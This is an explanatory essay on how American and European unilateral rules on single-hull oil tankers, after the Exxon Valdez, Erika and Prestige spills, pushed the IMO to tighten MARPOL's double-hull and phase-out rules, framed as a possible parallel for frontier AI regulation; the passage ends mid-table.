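# How national oil tanker rules forced global standards, and whether frontier AI rules could do the same

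## How rules for ships are made and who can impose them

Most of the rules on how to build and run an oil tanker come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency where governments agree on rules for international shipping. Governments adopted its treaty on pollution from ships, MARPOL, in 1973 and changed it by a protocol in 1978. Some governments have set, or threatened to set, stricter rules than MARPOL without waiting for the IMO. The United States did so after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, and the European Union did so after the Erika broke up off France in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002. Each time, the IMO tightened its own tanker rules within about a year and a half.

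People disagree about whether a government with busy ports should close them to ships that meet the global standard but not its own, or should first win agreement at the IMO. Defenders of unilateral action think the IMO acts only under such pressure, while critics think a patchwork of national rules disrupts trade and sends old ships to other countries' coasts. Governments that want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face much the same choice.

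### Why shipping has global rules

The Prestige had ties to many countries. A Japanese yard built the ship in the 1970s. A company registered in Liberia owned it, a Greek firm managed it, and it flew the flag of the Bahamas. The American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society (a private body that surveys ships and certifies that they meet technical standards), had certified it. Crown Resources, a Russian-owned oil trader based in Switzerland, chartered the ship for its last cargo, heavy fuel oil. Spain and France, where much of the oil came ashore, had none of these roles.

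If each of those countries had its own rules for hulls, no ship could be sure of meeting all of them. Ringbom (2016), in *The European Union and International Maritime Law*, adds that global rules are also needed because owners can more or less freely choose the country in which they register a ship. A government that holds its own fleet to a stricter standard raises that fleet's costs, and the owners can respond by "flagging out", or moving their ships to another country's register. Ringbom counts more than 40 EU laws on maritime safety, only five of which apply solely to ships under the flags of member states.

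States also have a strong habit of making these rules at the IMO. Governments and shipping companies watch for what they regard as "unilateral tendencies", in Ringbom's phrase, and national or regional burdens on foreign ships generally cause disputes.

### Flag, port and coastal states

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a government's power over a ship depends on whether the ship flies its flag, calls at its port or only passes its coast. The relevant articles are in the parts of the treaty titled *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone* and *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*.

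The United States is not a party to the convention, but *Maritime Transit and the High Seas*, a textbook chapter, reports that some American courts treat it as a statement of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed the convention.

The **flag state** is the country where a ship is registered. Each country decides which ships it will register, though IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* points to two conditions, a "genuine link" between the ship and the country and effective control of the ship by that country. Article 211(2) of UNCLOS requires flag states to adopt pollution rules with at least the same effect as the generally accepted international ones, so the IMO standard is a minimum that a government may exceed for its own fleet. Flag states also inspect their ships and issue the certificates the ships carry. Article 217(3) requires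 other countries to accept those certificates unless they have clear grounds to think that the ship's condition does not match them.

Not everyone trusts this arrangement. In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels* (2006), the record of a January 2003 hearing, Senator Ernest Hollings complains that the United States had to rely on inspectors from countries that do not police safety as it does. The worry centres on open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners. A law journal article, *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), argues that concern about these registries' ability to control distant owners has largely subsided.

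The legal basis for unilateral action is the power of the **port state**, the country whose port a ship enters. Ships have no general right to enter a foreign port, so a government may attach conditions to entry. Article 211(3) presupposes this power by requiring countries that set "particular requirements" against pollution as a condition of entry to publish them and report them to the IMO. It does not require the conditions to match MARPOL or the IMO to approve them. Article 25(2) also lets the country take steps in its coastal waters against a ship that is heading for port in breach of the conditions.

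How far a port state may go is less clear. According to Ringbom, the limits come mostly from general international law, which requires entry conditions to be non-discriminatory, proportionate and adopted in good faith, and not to amount to an abuse of right. He concludes that port states have "considerable latitude". UNCLOS also has a few limits relevant to a ban. Article 227 forbids discrimination against the ships of any country, and Article 195 requires governments fighting pollution not to shift the hazard from one area to another. A ban that sends old tankers elsewhere may conflict with Article 195, though the article's wording is broad and a ban that makes owners scrap their ships would comply.

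In practice, a country's size limits this power, because ships will avoid a small country with strict conditions and use a laxer neighbour's port instead. Ringbom thinks this is probably why mainly the United States and the EU have used it. By his figures, about a third of the world's shipping starts or ends its voyage at an EU port.

The **coastal state**, the country whose coast a ship passes, has much less power over how the ship is built. Its territorial sea reaches up to 12 nautical miles from shore, and foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through it, meaning a continuous voyage that does not harm the country's peace, order or security. The coastal state may regulate traffic there, confine tankers to particular sea lanes and make rules against pollution. But under Article 21(2), these rules may not apply to the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships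 unless the rules give effect to generally accepted international standards.

Further out, in the exclusive economic zone, which can extend up to 200 nautical miles from the shore, Article 211(5) allows a coastal state to make only those laws on pollution from ships that follow the international rules. The state can ask the IMO to approve extra measures for a sensitive area, but Article 211(6)(c) again excludes design standards of its own. A notable exception is Article 234, which gives coastal states more freedom to regulate in waters that ice covers for most of the year.

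So Spain could not have required the Prestige to have a double hull, because the tanker was only sailing past. The United States follows the same rule, although it is not a party to the convention. Rear Admiral Paul Pluta of the US Coast Guard told the Senate Committee in 2003 that the American double-hull requirement does not apply to foreign ships in innocent passage through US waters.

### How governments amend MARPOL

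The detailed tanker rules are in an annex to MARPOL, so governments can change them without negotiating a new treaty. A country that is party to MARPOL sends a proposal to the IMO, whose Secretary-General circulates it to all IMO members and MARPOL parties at least six months before the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC) debates it. Adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting.

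After that the amendment takes effect by "tacit acceptance", in which silence counts as consent. Older treaties required a set share of the parties, typically two thirds, to accept each amendment expressly, which caused long delays, according to the IMO. Now the committee sets a date on which the amendment counts as accepted, unless objections have come from one third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' size). The period for objections must last at least ten months, according to *Article 16 amendments*, a copy of the MARPOL article on the South African legal site acts.co.za.

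The first double-hull rules went through this procedure. The committee adopted them on 6 March 1992 in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.52(32)* (1992) and set the date of acceptance ten months later, on 6 January 1993, the shortest period the treaty permits. They came into force six months after that, on 6 July 1993, so the whole process took sixteen months. The amendments of December 2003 took just as long and came into force in April 2005.

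Under the tonnage test, countries with large registers could in principle block an amendment with far fewer than a third of the parties. A single government cannot block an amendment, but it can opt out. Before the amendment comes into force, the government may declare that it does not accept the change, or notify the Secretary-General that the change will not bind it without its express approval. The amendment then binds the other parties but not that country.

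### Single hulls, double hulls and what lies between

A single-hull tanker has one layer of steel between its cargo and the sea. If the ship runs aground and tears its bottom, oil leaks out until the pressure of the oil in the tank equals the pressure of the water outside. If a ship sits 15 metres deep in the water and has a 20-metre column of crude in its tanks, the sea can hold up only part of that column. Seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre and this crude 0.9, so the sea can support 15 × 1.025 / 0.9, or about 17 metres of oil. The top 3 metres, about 15 per cent of the oil, run out. This ignores waves, currents and any change in how deep the ship sits. A collision that opens the side can spill much more, because seawater is heavier than oil and runs in through the hole, pushing out the oil below the hole.

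A tanker sailing without cargo needs water in some of its tanks as ballast, to keep it stable. Segregated ballast tanks carry only this water, so they are empty when the ship is loaded with oil. As an early form of protection, the 1978 protocol required builders to place these tanks where the impact of a collision or grounding "is likely to be greatest", according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. The tanks protect only the parts of the hull that they cover.

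A double bottom is a second floor above the outer one, and it helps in a grounding. Double sides do the same job in a collision. A double hull combines the two along the whole length of the cargo tanks, so that an impact must cross the gap and break a second layer of steel before any oil escapes. A violent enough impact will do that, and much depends on the width of the gap. The 1992 rule, Regulation 13F, covers new tankers, with the full requirement starting at 5,000 tonnes deadweight (the weight a ship can carry). For these the gap at the sides must be at least

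$$w = 0.5 + \frac{DW}{20{,}000} \text{ metres},$$

where $DW$ is the deadweight, with a minimum of 1 metre and no need to exceed 2. The 2-metre figure therefore applies from 30,000 tonnes upwards. At the bottom the gap is one fifteenth of the ship's breadth, within the same limits.

Regulation 13F also allows an alternative, the mid-deck tanker. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal partition divides the cargo tanks into an upper and a lower part. The idea is to keep the column of oil resting on the bottom so short that the sea outside always presses harder than the oil inside. A hole in the bottom then lets water in and very little oil out. The condition is

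$$f \, h_c \, \rho_c \, g + 100\,\Delta p \le d_n \, \rho_s \, g,$$

where $h_c$ is the height of the oil in contact with the bottom, $\rho_c$ and $\rho_s$ are the densities of the oil and the seawater, $d_n$ is the ship's shallowest operating depth in the water, $\Delta p$ is the vapour pressure that the tank's valves allow, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $f$ is a safety factor of 1.1. For the ship in the example, with valves set at 0.2 bar, the lower tank could hold about 13.5 metres of oil. The American delegation doubted a design that nobody had built, and the US Coast Guard reserved its position on the new rules partly for that reason, as MarineLink's *Double Hull Update* reported in 1992.

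All of these designs address collisions and groundings, but the Erika suffered neither. According to the IMO's summary, French and Maltese investigators blamed her structural failure on age, corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys. A second hull does not prevent corrosion, and it adds enclosed spaces that need inspection. Under Regulation 13F, governments approving a design must consider how crews and surveyors will maintain and inspect those spaces.

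Tankers last for decades, so a rule for new ships alone would have left single hulls at sea for a long time. Regulation 13G, adopted with 13F, set a phase-out schedule for existing ships, a table of the ages or dates at which single-hull tankers must stop trading or convert. In the 1992 version, most of the oldest designs had to comply at 25 years, and tankers with protected ballast tanks at 30. IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers* attributes the slow pace to limited shipyard capacity. A later rule, Regulation 13H, barred single-hull tankers from carrying the heaviest oils. Since 2007, regulations 13F, 13G and 13H have been numbered 19, 20 and 21. Pluta told the Senate Committee that the 1992 amendments "fell short of the phase-out scheme" that Congress had already written into American law.

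## The American case for acting alone after Exxon Valdez

American defenders of unilateral action point to the order of events. The IMO had never required double hulls before Congress did in 1990, and within nineteen months it had adopted a similar rule for the rest of the world. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, who said he had negotiated the phase-out of single hulls himself, gave this account at a 2003 hearing of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He said that long before the Exxon Valdez spill, a fellow senator had sent him to a meeting in London to talk about single-hull tankers, and added, "I wish they had listened to us then." When Congress took up its own rule, critics abroad called it too stringent and aggressive, but Congress passed it anyway.

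Timothy Keeney of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency for oceans and weather, made a more general argument at the same hearing. He accepted that uniform rules suit a global industry and that differing national rules raise its costs. But agreement at the IMO can take a long time, he said, and because the organization works mostly by consensus, a country may not get the result it wants. Governments with oil on their beaches come under heavy pressure to act at once, and may decide that a domestic law protects them best. This view has lasted, and Blank Rome's *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a 2024 retrospective by an American law firm, calls the act a "congressional success story".

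### From the spill to the statute

The Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons (258,000 barrels) of crude oil. By Stevens's account, the oil spread over 350 miles of shoreline. According to Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*, Alaska's official commission on the spill cited a US Coast Guard report estimating that a double hull could have reduced the spill by up to 60 per cent.

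For fifteen years before the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress tried and failed to pass an oil spill law, even after the wrecks of the Argo Merchant in American waters and the Amoco Cadiz abroad (Archer, 1996, *Oil Tankers & Pollution Laws*). The Alaskan spill made a law of some kind very likely, but it did not settle whether tankers would need double hulls. In June 1990, the House bill required them, while the Senate bill called only for a study (Crow, 1990, *Watching Washington Views on Double Hulls*).

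Oil and shipping companies urged Congress to wait until the National Academy of Sciences had finished its study of tanker design. The delay did not help them, because more tankers had accidents in the meantime, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* pointed out. One of them spilled Alaskan crude that fouled the Californian coast early in 1990. The senators negotiating the final text came round to requiring a phase-out of single-hull tankers, and so did the administration of President George H. W. Bush. The plan the administration endorsed would have retired these tankers from 2000 onwards as they turned 25, but the negotiators agreed to start in 1995, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Conferees Agree on Tanker Requirements* (1990).

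The House approved the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA 90) by 360 votes to 0 on 3 August 1990, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 671* (1990), and Bush signed it on 18 August.

The companies had a real engineering objection as well as a financial one. Some experts doubted that double hulls were safer, and thought a double-hull ship might lose more oil than a single-hull one in a serious accident at speed. Tanker owners proposed the mid-deck design instead, but Congress and the Coast Guard rejected it. Double hulls also added perhaps 15 per cent to the price of a new ship, by Archer's figures. The academy's research arm, the National Research Council, published its findings on double hulls in 1991, when the law was already in force. The findings mostly supported the law, since the council's committee concluded that double hulls would reduce the outflow of oil after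 an accident, according to a later review from the National Academies Press.

### How section 4115 works

The hull rule, section 4115 of the act, applies to any vessel that carries oil in bulk as cargo in waters under American jurisdiction, whatever flag it flies. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) reprints the full text.

A new tanker needs a double hull from the start if its owner signed the building contract on or after 30 June 1990, or if the yard delivered it on or after 1 January 1994. The first date fell seven weeks before Bush signed the act, so owners could not use those weeks to order single-hull ships for the American trade. The second date covered ships ordered earlier but delivered in 1994 or later. Vessels under 5,000 gross tons may instead carry a "double containment system" that the government judges as effective as a double hull.

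Congress set its limits in gross tonnage and the IMO set its limits in deadweight, and there is no fixed conversion between them. For tankers, 30,000 gross tons is very roughly 60,000 tonnes deadweight.

Existing ships follow a phase-out schedule in three size bands. In each band the law sets an age above which a single-hull tanker may no longer operate in American waters, and lowers that age in steps:

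| Gross tons | From Jan 1995 | From Jan 2000 | From Jan 2005 | From Jan 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to under 15,000 | 40 years | 35 years | 25 years | No single hulls |
| 15,000 to under 30,000 | 40 years | 30 years | 25 years | No single hulls |
| 30,000 and over | 28 years | 23 years | 23 years | No single hulls |

A tanker with a double bottom or double sides, but not both, gets five more years at every step, with a final date of 1 January 2015. Single-hull vessels under 5,000 gross tons have no age limit but must also stop in 2015. Rear Admiral Paul Pluta of the Coast Guard told the Senate hearing that the Prestige, which was 26 years old when it sank off Spain in November 2002, had passed its American limit on 1 January 2000.

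The five extra years gave owners a reason to fit a cheap second bottom to an old ship, but under the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000), adding only a double bottom or only double sides after 18 August 1990 does not change a ship's retirement date.

Congress also wanted protection from the single-hull ships that would still be sailing in the meantime, so it gave the Coast Guard twelve months to write structural and operational rules for them. The final rules came out in July 1996 and January 1997, about five years late. Acting alone had produced a statute quickly, but the Coast Guard still took years to work out the details.

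### The offshore exemption

An exemption let the largest single-hull tankers keep delivering oil to the United States. Until 1 January 2015, the double-hull rule did not apply to ships that unloaded at a licensed deepwater port or transferred their cargo to another vessel (a practice called lightering) in a designated zone more than 60 miles from the coast. By 2003 the United States had one such port, the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port, and three lightering zones, all in the Gulf of Mexico. Few small tankers can use these places economically, but offshore unloading is a normal way for crude carriers of 200,000 tonnes deadweight and more to deliver oil to the United States.

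The exemption mattered more because of Regulation 13G, the phase-out rule for existing tankers that the IMO adopted in 1992. The rule generally retired the oldest designs at 25 years, but let owners keep them trading until 30 if they carried less cargo under **hydrostatically balanced loading**. This means filling a tank only to a level where the sea outside presses harder than the oil inside. The mid-deck design relies on the same principle. A tanker sitting 15 metres deep could load its crude to just under 17 metres instead of 20, and in practice to somewhat less, because a lighter ship floats higher.

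OPA 90 gives no credit for this kind of loading, but a ship that unloads offshore does not need it, because the exemption frees the ship from the American age limits. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the law in 1998 concluded that the combination had "virtually nullified" the age requirement for single-hull tankers of 150,000 tonnes deadweight and more. It expected such ships to keep delivering oil to the United States until 2015, at ages up to 30. Tankers of 60,000 to 150,000 tonnes, which mostly have to come into port, would have to stop at 23 or 25.

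The committee noted that if the IMO had not allowed the extension to 30 years, these large ships would have lost the right to trade internationally at 25 and could not have carried cargo to the United States at all. So in the late 1990s, the IMO's age limit, rather than the American one, constrained the ships that could spill the most.

The committee also worried that the exemption would attract old ships, since Japan and Korea were discouraging them from using their ports. (In Europe the worry was about old ships that the American law turned away.) The committee recommended that the Coast Guard inspect tankers unloading offshore as closely as those that come into port.

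### What the IMO adopted

The Coast Guard knew from the beginning that the law would reach beyond American waters, because foreign ships carried a large part of the country's imported oil. The Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) gives this as the reason for also taking the matter to the IMO. In November 1990, three months after Bush signed the act, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement to the 30th session of the Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 30). (Pluta dated the proposal to 1991, but both the Coast Guard's rule and the National Research Council give November 1990.) The committee approved a draft of Regulation 13F for circulation in July 1991, a working group revised it that November, and MEPC 32 adopted it together with 13G on 6 March 1992, almost three years after the spill and a little over eighteen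 months after the act.

The two sets of rules share a purpose and differ in most of their particulars:

| | OPA 90, section 4115 | Regulations 13F and 13G, 1992 version |
|---|---|---|
| **New tankers** | | |
| Smallest ship covered | No minimum; under 5,000 gross tons, double containment can replace the double hull | 600 tonnes deadweight; below 5,000 tonnes, a double bottom and small cargo tanks are enough |
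| Building contract | On or after 30 June 1990 | On or after 6 July 1993 |
| Delivery | On or after 1 January 1994 | On or after 6 July 1996 |
| Other designs | None for ships of 5,000 gross tons and over | Mid-deck tankers, and any design the MEPC approves as giving at least equal protection |
| **Existing tankers** | | |
| Ships covered | Age limits from 5,000 gross tons; a final date of 2015 for smaller ones | Crude carriers from 20,000 tonnes deadweight, product carriers from 30,000 |
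| Start of phase-out | 1 January 1995 | 6 July 1995 |
| Age limit | Falls from 40 to 25, or from 28 to 23 for the largest; five years more with a double bottom or double sides | 25 years for the oldest designs; 30 for ships with protected ballast tanks |
| Hydrostatic loading | No credit | Extends the limit from 25 to 30 years |
| Final date | 2010, or 2015 with a double bottom or double sides | None; the National Research Council expected the last single hulls to go by 2023 |
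| Unloading offshore | Exempt until 2015 | No exemption |

Because the contract dates were three years apart, an owner in 1992 could still legally order a single-hull tanker, take delivery before July 1996 and trade it almost anywhere for up to thirty years, but the ship could never call at an ordinary American port.

For some existing ships, the IMO rules were stricter than American law, despite Pluta's remark that they "fell short" of it. OPA 90 was stricter on large, newer ships. It barred a large single-hull tanker delivered in 1990 from American ports from January 2010, when the ship would be about 20 years old, while the 1992 version of Regulation 13G let it trade until 2020. But 13G was stricter on older and smaller ships. Under OPA 90, a crude carrier of 20,000 gross tons delivered in 1968 with a plain single hull could call at American ports until the end of 1999. Regulation 13G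 would have stopped it in July 1995, or in 1998 if it used hydrostatic loading. Coast Guard staff, writing in MarineLink in 1992, counted about 40 American tankers that 13G would affect sooner than OPA 90.

Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO Group Approves Enhanced Design Rules for Tankers* (1992) mentions concern among some in shipping that the IMO would force large numbers of tankers to be scrapped after 22 to 24 years, close to the American limit for big ships. When the committee chose 25 and 30 years instead, Intertanko, the association of independent tanker owners, said it was "very satisfied". Its managing director, Tormod Rafgard, had argued for two years against limiting tanker design to one concept, and 13F allowed for others.

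Congress had required double hulls without specifying the width of the gap between the two layers of steel. The Coast Guard issued stopgap guidance in September 1990, then published regulations in August 1992, five months after MEPC 32. On hull dimensions, these regulations were consistent with the IMO's 13F. The United States had taken part in drafting 13F, so it was not copying a foreign standard. The agreement meant that a shipyard could build one double hull that satisfied both regimes, which it could not have counted on if each had chosen its own width.

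According to Transport Canada, the standards that Canada adopted in 1993 for its own tankers and for foreign tankers in its waters drew on both MARPOL and OPA 90.

### Why the United States did not accept the rules it had prompted

The United States was the only country to reserve its position at MEPC 32. Rear Admiral Gene Henn, who led its delegation, nonetheless said the country fully supported the principles of 13F and 13G because they were the principles of OPA 90.

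The plainest reason was legal. OPA 90 accepts only double hulls for tankers of 5,000 gross tons and over, and the Coast Guard could not approve another design for them unless Congress amended the act. Regulation 13F, however, treated mid-deck tankers as equivalent to double-hull ones.

This split reflected a disagreement about how to compare tanker designs. Most delegations relied on an IMO study whose steering committee found the double hull and the mid-deck tanker equivalent in the total amount of oil they would lose. The United States reserved its position on that finding too. The Coast Guard then began its own computer modelling, which would also compare the chance of losing no oil. That measure favours the double hull, because its inner layer may stay whole in a light grounding and keep all the oil in, whereas any hole in a mid-deck tanker's single bottom opens a cargo tank to the sea.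 A government could reasonably prefer the mid-deck ship in some conditions if it cared most about the average spill, but not if it wanted as few spills as possible. In December 1992 the Coast Guard reported to Congress that it had found no design equivalent to the double hull for preventing outflow in groundings, though it acknowledged that the methods for comparing designs had shortcomings.

The phase-out dates were the other obstacle. The American delegation complained that the IMO had been too lenient, but also that 13G was more severe than OPA 90 for certain sizes of ship.

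On 23 December 1992, two weeks before the amendments would count as accepted, the United States deposited a declaration with the IMO that 13F and 13G would not enter into force for it without its express approval. By opting out instead of objecting, the United States let the rules take effect for the rest of the world while staying outside them.

The United States did the same ten years later. In April 2001, after the Erika spill, the IMO adopted a faster schedule under 13G. Pluta said the United States had helped France bring the proposed dates as close as possible to the American ones, but the remaining differences were too large for Washington. MarineLink reported that the new schedule would bind the United States automatically on 1 September 2002 if it did nothing, so on 12 February 2002 the American embassy in London deposited another declaration requiring express approval.

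In a Federal Register notice (2002), the Coast Guard said that the United States would not object to the amendment but still regarded OPA 90 as the more stringent rule. In the public consultation, everyone at a September 2001 meeting and nine of the ten people and groups who wrote in wanted to keep the American schedule. The tenth wanted the Coast Guard to accept the American Underpressure System, an alternative to double hulls. The Coast Guard said Congress had considered and rejected that system when it wrote OPA 90.

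The declaration stopped the tacit acceptance procedure from binding the United States by treaty to a second, conflicting schedule. A tanker arriving in Houston had to meet OPA 90 both before and after the declaration. A foreign owner who traded worldwide had to check a ship against both schedules, and a mid-deck tanker with valid MARPOL papers still could not discharge at an American port.

The United States kept up this practice even as the differences that had caused it narrowed. When the IMO revised 13G again and added 13H, the new dates came closer to the American ones, according to FreightWaves' *Coast Guard tells IMO U.S. must approve MARPOL regulations*, but the United States again declared that its express approval was necessary. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (2006) records that it did the same on 25 January 2005 for regulations 19,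 20 and 21, the renumbered versions.

### What the fleet and spill figures can show

Double-hull ships made up 4 per cent of the world's tanker fleet in 1990 and 10 per cent in 1994, according to the National Research Council. Its committee called the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 "a catalyst for a major change" in tanker design.

The timing gives the American claim some support. Regulation 13F applied only to ships ordered from July 1993 or delivered from July 1996, so many of the double-hulled tankers afloat in 1994 were not subject to it. By then, OPA 90 had covered new orders for the American trade for more than three years. But owners could see 13F coming at least from July 1991, when the draft began to circulate. A tanker ordered in 1992 would trade for decades under whatever rules the IMO adopted, and some owners might have chosen a double hull for that reason alone. The committee said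 the rising share of double hulls was the only change in the fleet it could definitively attribute to the rules, but it did not separate the effect of the American rules from that of the international ones.

The figures also don't measure the effect of phasing out old ships, because neither schedule had forced out any tankers by 1994. Nine tenths of the fleet still lacked a double hull. Even before OPA 90, few tankers older than 25 years had traded to the United States.

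Another part of OPA 90 also gave owners a reason to build double hulls, which makes it harder still to credit section 4115 with the early ones. The act raised the basic limit on a tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, and removed the limit where a spill followed from gross negligence or a breach of certain federal rules. Archer describes how differently companies reacted. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, withdrew its crude and fuel-oil tankers from the American trade, citing "unacceptable and unbearable risks". Shell suspended shipments to the mainland, except for the large volumes it sent through the Louisiana port. Conoco announced that it would reduce its liability by building a larger, modern fleet with double hulls. Those ships would have counted towards the 10 per cent, though Conoco's stated motive was the liability rule.

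Supporters of the act more often point to the decline in oil spills. Pluta told the senators that tankers spilled 9.7 gallons for every million gallons shipped in 1990 and 2.7 in 1999, and Senator John McCain, who chaired the hearing, called the reduction a direct result of the act. The National Research Council found a similar fall between 1991 and 1995 but ruled out section 4115 as the cause, since the first compulsory retirements came in 1995 and the interim rules for single hulls came later. It credited owners' fear of the cost of a spill, stricter inspections by port states and classification societies, closer checks by the companies that charter tankers, and the liability provisions of OPA 90. Individual spills of more than a million gallons also dominate the statistics, so one unusual year can change the trend considerably.

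## The European case for acting alone after Erika and Prestige

The European case for acting alone began with the concern that single-hull tankers barred from the United States would keep trading in Europe. OPA 90 shut many of them out of American ports years before MARPOL would stop them trading altogether. In December 1999 the Erika broke up off Brittany with about 30,000 tonnes of heavy oil on board. Three months later the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, argued that Europe would have to match the American dates because tankers shut out of American ports could still call at European ones.

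European governments had already tried going through the IMO. After the tankers Aegean Sea and Braer spilled oil off La Coruña and the Shetland Islands in the winter of 1992–93, EU ministers backed IMO work to upgrade or retire ships built to earlier standards. When the Erika sank seven years later, the IMO had still not changed its 1992 timetable for old tankers.

### The ships America turned away

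The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)142-4* (2000) compares the American and international timetables for phasing out single-hull tankers. OPA 90 would tighten its limits for smaller tankers in 2005 and bar the last plain single hulls from American ports in 2010. MARPOL let the oldest designs trade until 2007 or, in some cases, 2012, and single-hull tankers with protected ballast tanks until as late as 2026. The Commission expected owners to move tankers that were barred from American ports but still allowed under MARPOL to other regions, so old tankers would carry a growing share of Europe's oil. It added that accident rates rise with a ship's age.

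A 1999 study for the Commission estimated that, on average from 2000 to 2025, 15 per cent of crude oil tankers would be illegal in American waters but still legal under MARPOL. It projected that the number of crude tankers above 20,000 tonnes deadweight diverted to Europe would peak in 2015, and that the effect on tankers carrying refined products would be smaller.

The 15 per cent is an estimate of the share of ships that owners would have a reason to move, and they could have sent those ships to Asia or Latin America instead of Europe. The memorandum's account of OPA 90 also leaves out the offshore exemption, which let the largest single-hull tankers keep supplying the United States until 2015, so their owners did not need to find work for them in Europe.

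America had not turned the Erika away. The ship was about 24 years old when it sank, according to Timothy Keeney of the American oceans agency, and OPA 90 still let tankers of its size trade in American waters past the age of 30. The Commission was forecasting what would happen after 2005, and the sinking gave it a political opportunity to act.

The Commission proposed to ban single-hull tankers of any flag from EU ports, and from the registers of EU countries, on a timetable close to the American one. It kept MARPOL's three categories for these ships. Category 1 covers the oldest designs, meaning crude carriers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight or more, and product carriers of 30,000 or more, that lack segregated ballast tanks in protective positions. Category 2 covers ships of the same sizes that have such tanks, generally built between 1982 and 1996. Category 3 covers smaller single-hull tankers,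 which the 1992 phase-out did not cover.

The Commission wanted Category 1 ships to stop trading at 23 years, and by 2005 at the latest. It also wanted to end the concession that let them trade until 30 if they used hydrostatically balanced loading. Category 2 ships would stop at 28 years, and by 2010 at the latest. Category 3 ships would stop at 25 or 30 years, depending on their ballast tanks, and by 2015 at the latest.

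The Commission estimated that the 2010 deadline would retire about 600 of the world's 2,000 Category 2 ships at once, and that the 2015 deadline would retire about 1,000 of the 3,000 ships in Category 3. The age limits would remove the rest earlier. The Commission thought shipyards could replace them, because the yards had enough spare capacity to build 10 to 14 million tonnes deadweight of double-hull tankers.

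The Commission's second reason for a European law was that MARPOL left flag states a lot of freedom to interpret the double-hull rules and grant waivers, so even the standards that governments had agreed on did not apply evenly. A condition of entry that every EU port enforced would not have this weakness. The Commission planned to notify the IMO of the law under Article 211(3) of UNCLOS, which covers port-entry conditions.

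### The threat of a regional ban

While the proposal went through the EU's institutions, some member states took the same idea to the IMO. In June 2000 France, Belgium and Germany sent a paper to MEPC 45 proposing earlier phase-out dates under Regulation 13G. Around the end of the year, EU transport ministers threatened to ban single-hull tankers unilaterally if there was no global action, according to Marine Link's *EU Passes Ban On Single Hull Tankers* (2001).

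The draft for the next session, MEPC 46, offered two timetables, A and B. Both would phase out Category 1 ships between January 2003 and January 2007, Marine Link reported. Japan's Ministry of Transport had studied how a 23-year age limit would affect these ships. Most were already 23 or 24 years old in 1999, so owners would soon scrap many of them under the existing rules. But the ministry still expected the limit to disrupt the tanker market when it took effect in January 2003.

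MEPC 46 adopted a new version of 13G on 27 April 2001. The European Union's *Considerations on COM(2000)142-4* (2002) describes its terms. Category 1 tankers would be phased out between 2003 and 2007, and Categories 2 and 3 by 2015. Category 1 ships could trade beyond 2005, and Category 2 ships beyond 2010, only if they passed the Condition Assessment Scheme (CAS), a special survey for structural weakness. Flag states could let some Category 2 and 3 ships run past their final dates, but port states could refuse to admit those ships, and the EU governments announced that they would do so.

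The EU then wrote the IMO's dates into its own law instead of setting separate ones. Ministers agreed on the text in June 2001, and Regulation 417/2002 followed on 18 February 2002. It applied from 1 September 2002, when the new 13G came into force. The regulation describes all three categories of tanker, including the small ships of Category 3, as important for trade between member states (European Union, 2002).

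The European Commission's judgement of this bargain changed after the Prestige sank in 2002. Marine Link had reported that the EU "claimed victory" at the IMO. In August 2001 the Commission called the outcome "largely in line" with its own proposal and welcomed a faster phase-out worldwide, according to the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2001). In December 2002 the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) described the same proposal as "watered down considerably". The dates support the later description. The age limit for Category 1 had moved from 23 years to between 26 and 30, and the final dates had moved from 2005 to 2007 for Category 1 and from 2010 to 2015 for Category 2.

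In this first round the EU threatened a stricter rule but never applied one.

### When the Prestige had to stop trading

The Prestige shows how much the dates mattered. It was a Category 1 tanker of about 82,000 tonnes deadweight, delivered in March 1976. In November 2002, when the ship was 26 years old, its hull split in a storm off Galicia while it was carrying 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It sank on 19 November.

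On 1 January 2000, OPA 90 lowered the age limit for tankers of 30,000 gross tons and over to 23 years. This closed American ports to the Prestige, which had turned 23 the previous March.

Under the 1992 version of 13G, a Category 1 tanker had to stop trading at 25 years old, which for the Prestige meant March 2001. It could continue until it was 30, or March 2006 for the Prestige, if it kept protective tanks along its sides or bottom free of cargo, or used hydrostatic loading. Any Category 1 tanker still trading legally at 26 must have relied on one of these exceptions.

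The 2001 version of the IMO timetable set a final year for ships delivered in each year, and a ship had to stop operating on the anniversary of its delivery in that final year. For Category 1 ships delivered in 1976 and 1977, the final year was 2005. After the sinking, FreightWaves' *Sunk Tanker “Prestige” Was Due to Be Scrapped by 2005* reported the same deadline. The Prestige therefore had until March 2005 under both MARPOL and Regulation 417/2002.

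Regulation 1726/2003, the EU's response to the Prestige disaster, set 2003 as the final year for Category 1 ships delivered in 1980 or earlier. It took effect on 21 October 2003, after that year's anniversary of the Prestige's delivery, so the ban would have applied to the ship immediately.

| Rule | Where it applied | When the Prestige had to stop |
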